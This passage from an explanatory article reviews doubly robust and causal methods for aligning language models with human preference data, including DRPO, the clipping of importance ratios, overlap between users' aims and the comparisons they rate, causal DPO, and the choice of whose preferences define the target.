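| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% | 44.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. DR-CPO did best at avoiding hate speech, which is relatively easy to predict. On the Hong Kong texts, the outcome model was a simple regression that predicted poorly, and adding it to CPO made the results worse. A bad outcome model doesn't bias the estimate if the weights are correct, but it can add enough noise to produce a worse policy.

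In another test, Lin and colleagues trained the Hong Kong outcome model on ratings multiplied by −1. The method that used only an outcome model then lost to its correctly trained version in 54.6% of 600 comparisons. DR-CPO won 54.4% of comparisons against its own correctly trained version, a result they leave to future work. With an unbiased estimate, one would expect no change on average. One possible explanation is that a reversed model predicts about −60 for a text rated 60, so the rating minus the prediction, Y − g, is about 120 instead of roughly zero. This would give the randomised ratings a much stronger effect on each update.

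### Doubly robust alignment with preference pairs

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the pairwise comparisons that most developers collect. Its target is the total preference for a policy, the probability that a randomly chosen response from that policy beats one from the reference policy. This equals the policy's average Borda count when the alternatives come from the reference policy, so it measures how often people prefer a response but not how strongly they prefer it.

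Suppose an annotator compares y₁ and y₂, both drawn from the reference policy. Let Z be 1 if y₁ wins and 0 otherwise, and let g(y, y′) be a preference model's predicted chance that y beats y′. With w₁ and w₂ as the ratios of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, the estimate from one comparison is

½ E_π[ g(y, y₁) + g(y, y₂) ] + ½ ( w₁ − w₂ )( Z − g(y₁, y₂) ).

The expectation term averages the preference model's predictions of how likely fresh responses from the new policy are to beat y₁ and y₂. The remaining term corrects these predictions using the annotator's vote. If the preference model gave y₁ a 60% chance of beating y₂ and y₁ won, then Z − g = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the new policy is also 1.5 times as likely as the reference to generate y₁ and half as likely to generate y₂, the correction raises the estimate by ½ × (1.5 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2.

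Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) maximises the average preference estimate minus a KL penalty. The estimate relies on either the preference model or the reference policy being correct. The reference policy is correct if it matches how the stored responses were generated, but developers may not know how they were generated when they came from other models.

The main theorem doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. It defines regret as the difference in total preference between the best policy in the class and the one DRPO finds, and proves that regret is at most proportional to

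β + √(v/n) + v/n + ( error in reference policy ) × ( error in preference model ),

where n is the number of comparisons and v measures the complexity of the policy class. With unlimited data and a penalty that shrinks to zero, regret disappears if either error is zero. If both errors are 0.1, their product is only 0.01. When Bradley–Terry does hold, Xu and colleagues prove that the reward model's error enters PPO's bound on its own, as the reference policy's error does in DPO's. These are upper limits, so they don't guarantee that DRPO finds a better policy in any particular case.

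Under the theorem, the target is fixed for a given reference policy, but changing the reference policy can change the best response. In the earlier cycle, annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by 60 to 40. If the reference policy produces b 60% of the time and a and c 20% each, a has the highest total preference, at 54%. If it produces c 60% of the time and a and b 20% each, b has the highest. No single reward function can represent the cycle, but DRPO can still find the best response to the reference policy's responses.

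Xu and colleagues first tested the estimate on film reviews written by a small language model, with a sentiment classifier supplying the preferences. The true total preference for the new policy was 68.1%. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy wrong by using a model without fine-tuning. Across 500 simulations, when both were wrong, the error hardly fell as the number of comparisons rose above 800. The error was much smaller when either was right, and close to zero when both were right and there were 1,500 comparisons.

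Further experiments with DRPO used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts and answer users' questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred DRPO's summaries to those from DPO and PPO. On the questions, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons against PPO and roughly matched DPO, while a version with a more general preference model did best. GPT-4o-mini's instructions favoured shorter summaries, so the summary results partly reflect those instructions rather than the annotators' preferences, which define the target.

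Xu and colleagues still clip DRPO's ratios to between 0.04 and 2.5 during training, a range they describe as wide. But the ratio in their formula covers a whole response, and summaries can be 128 tokens long. At that length, the ratio reaches 2.5 if the new policy makes each token only 0.7% more likely than the reference policy does.

When a ratio exceeds the limit, the correction is too small. With a cap of 2.5, for example, it removes only a quarter of the preference model's error on a response whose true ratio is 10. Clipping does no harm if the preference model is right, because there is no error to remove, but if the model is wrong, the estimate can stay biased even with an exact reference policy and unlimited data. The theorem assumes bounded ratios but doesn't include this clipping, so it applies to the training method as implemented only if the ratios stay within the limits. Xu and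 colleagues used caps of 40 and 100 in the film review experiment to show double robustness more clearly, so the experiment doesn't show that double robustness holds under the much tighter limits used in training.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a small set of reliable human labels with a large set of biased AI labels. It proves that one of its estimates has the smallest achievable large-sample variance for a fixed policy. The policy changes during training, so this result alone doesn't guarantee the best final policy.

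### Overlap between users' aims and what they rate

All of these corrections need ratings for comparisons like the ones the new policy will face. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions that together let preference data show how people would judge a comparison they weren't given:

- The recorded label is the choice that person would make for that prompt and pair.
- No unrecorded factor affects both which comparisons people judge and what they prefer.
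- Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

No dataset can cover every text, so the last condition is relaxed to require only that the data cover combinations of the features that affect preferences, such as tone and truthfulness. If users have different aims, each combination must also have some chance of appearing for every aim.

One experiment tested the effect of weak overlap with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and instruction following. The reward depended on both scores, and the experiment varied their correlation in the training data. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the better response.

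| Correlation in training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Test data with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar data would hardly notice the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, close to the third column. Unlimited data could still separate the two features unless they were perfectly correlated.

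Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment used HH-RLHF, in which one group of annotators judged helpfulness and another judged harmlessness. The groups also wrote different prompts, since people testing for harm tried to provoke harmful responses. The experiment used synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as a helpfulness judgement on a harmful request, and varied how often each aim appeared with the other group's prompts.

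When aims and prompts always matched, as in the original data, three reward models were all less than 55% accurate on the missing combinations. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatches. A model with separate scoring for each aim did better than a standard one, and training it to keep the user's aim out of its internal representation of the text helped further. These designs made better use of limited overlap but still needed some. The method fits reward models without importance ratios, so it has none to clip, though a later PPO stage would usually introduce them.

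### Causal DPO

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to remove confounding from DPO by adjusting for recorded context. Topic, style and users' aims can all influence both the texts in a dataset and the votes. In their experiments, the context u is the annotators' task in HH-RLHF, or the forum in a dataset of votes from 18 Reddit communities. The adjusted chance that y beats y′ is

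Σ_u P(y beats y′ | x, u) · P(u).

Suppose 90% of voters on an academic forum and 20% on a casual one prefer a formal answer, and 80% of the votes come from the academic forum. In the raw data, 76% of votes favor the formal answer. Weighting the two forums equally lowers that figure to 55%. Le and colleagues use equal weights when there are few contexts, which is itself a choice of target population because a small forum then counts as much as a large one.

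Their algorithm doesn't appear to estimate the adjusted figure. For each vote, it inserts several randomly chosen contexts into the prompt and trains on the same vote under each. In the example, the training data would show 76% support for the formal answer whether the prompt named the academic forum or the casual one. A flexible model would therefore learn 76% for both, and averaging over contexts would still give 76%. Proper adjustment would require training on each vote with its original context, then averaging the model's predictions over contexts.

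Even then, overlap would be a problem, because a harmlessness prompt in HH-RLHF has no helpfulness vote and a question on one forum has no votes from the others. The adjustment would depend on the predictions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models got wrong almost half the time.

Le and colleagues nevertheless report improvements. On the Reddit data, a 3-billion-parameter model ranked held-out pairs correctly 64.5% of the time when trained with causal DPO and 58.6% with DPO. All their accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. The held-out pairs also share the training data's confounding, so predicting them better isn't evidence of successful adjustment. When AI judges compared the same model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones, causal DPO beat DPO by 0.5 points with one judge and 14 with another.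 The gains may come from training on several versions of each prompt. A control with meaningless context labels could test this.

Causal DPO's guarantee depends on recording every confounder and fitting the right probability within each context. Clipping doesn't affect the guarantee because the method uses no importance weights.

### Where the outcome model has to guess

Where no comparable data exist, as at stage I in the chemotherapy example, no weighted record can correct the outcome model's predictions. The model can only extrapolate, like the straight line through groups A and B that underestimated the effect in group C. More records of the same kind wouldn't remove its error.

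Aouali (2026) explains in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* that this problem grows with the number of possible actions in systems such as online recommenders. When the data cover few of the options, outcome models extrapolate badly and inverse weights become very noisy. Aouali also finds that better estimates don't necessarily lead to better policies, because the resulting objectives can be hard to optimise. On datasets with up to a million actions, simpler weighted-likelihood objectives did better than sophisticated estimators. A language model chooses among far more responses than that, although similarities between texts can help it generalise.

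### Whose preferences the target contains

Random assignment stops readers from choosing their own texts, but it doesn't make the readers representative of anyone else. When Lin and colleagues asked people to compare 200 pairs of Hong Kong texts, agreement was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so little agreement, the best text could depend heavily on which readers the population includes.

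According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), the central challenge for statistics is "to decide what target should be estimated in the first place". Doubly robust methods make the target explicit but don't help choose it. If the company with the admissions chatbot defined its target as the preferences of its mostly high-income customers, a perfect estimate would still favour answers that leave out the Pell Grant.
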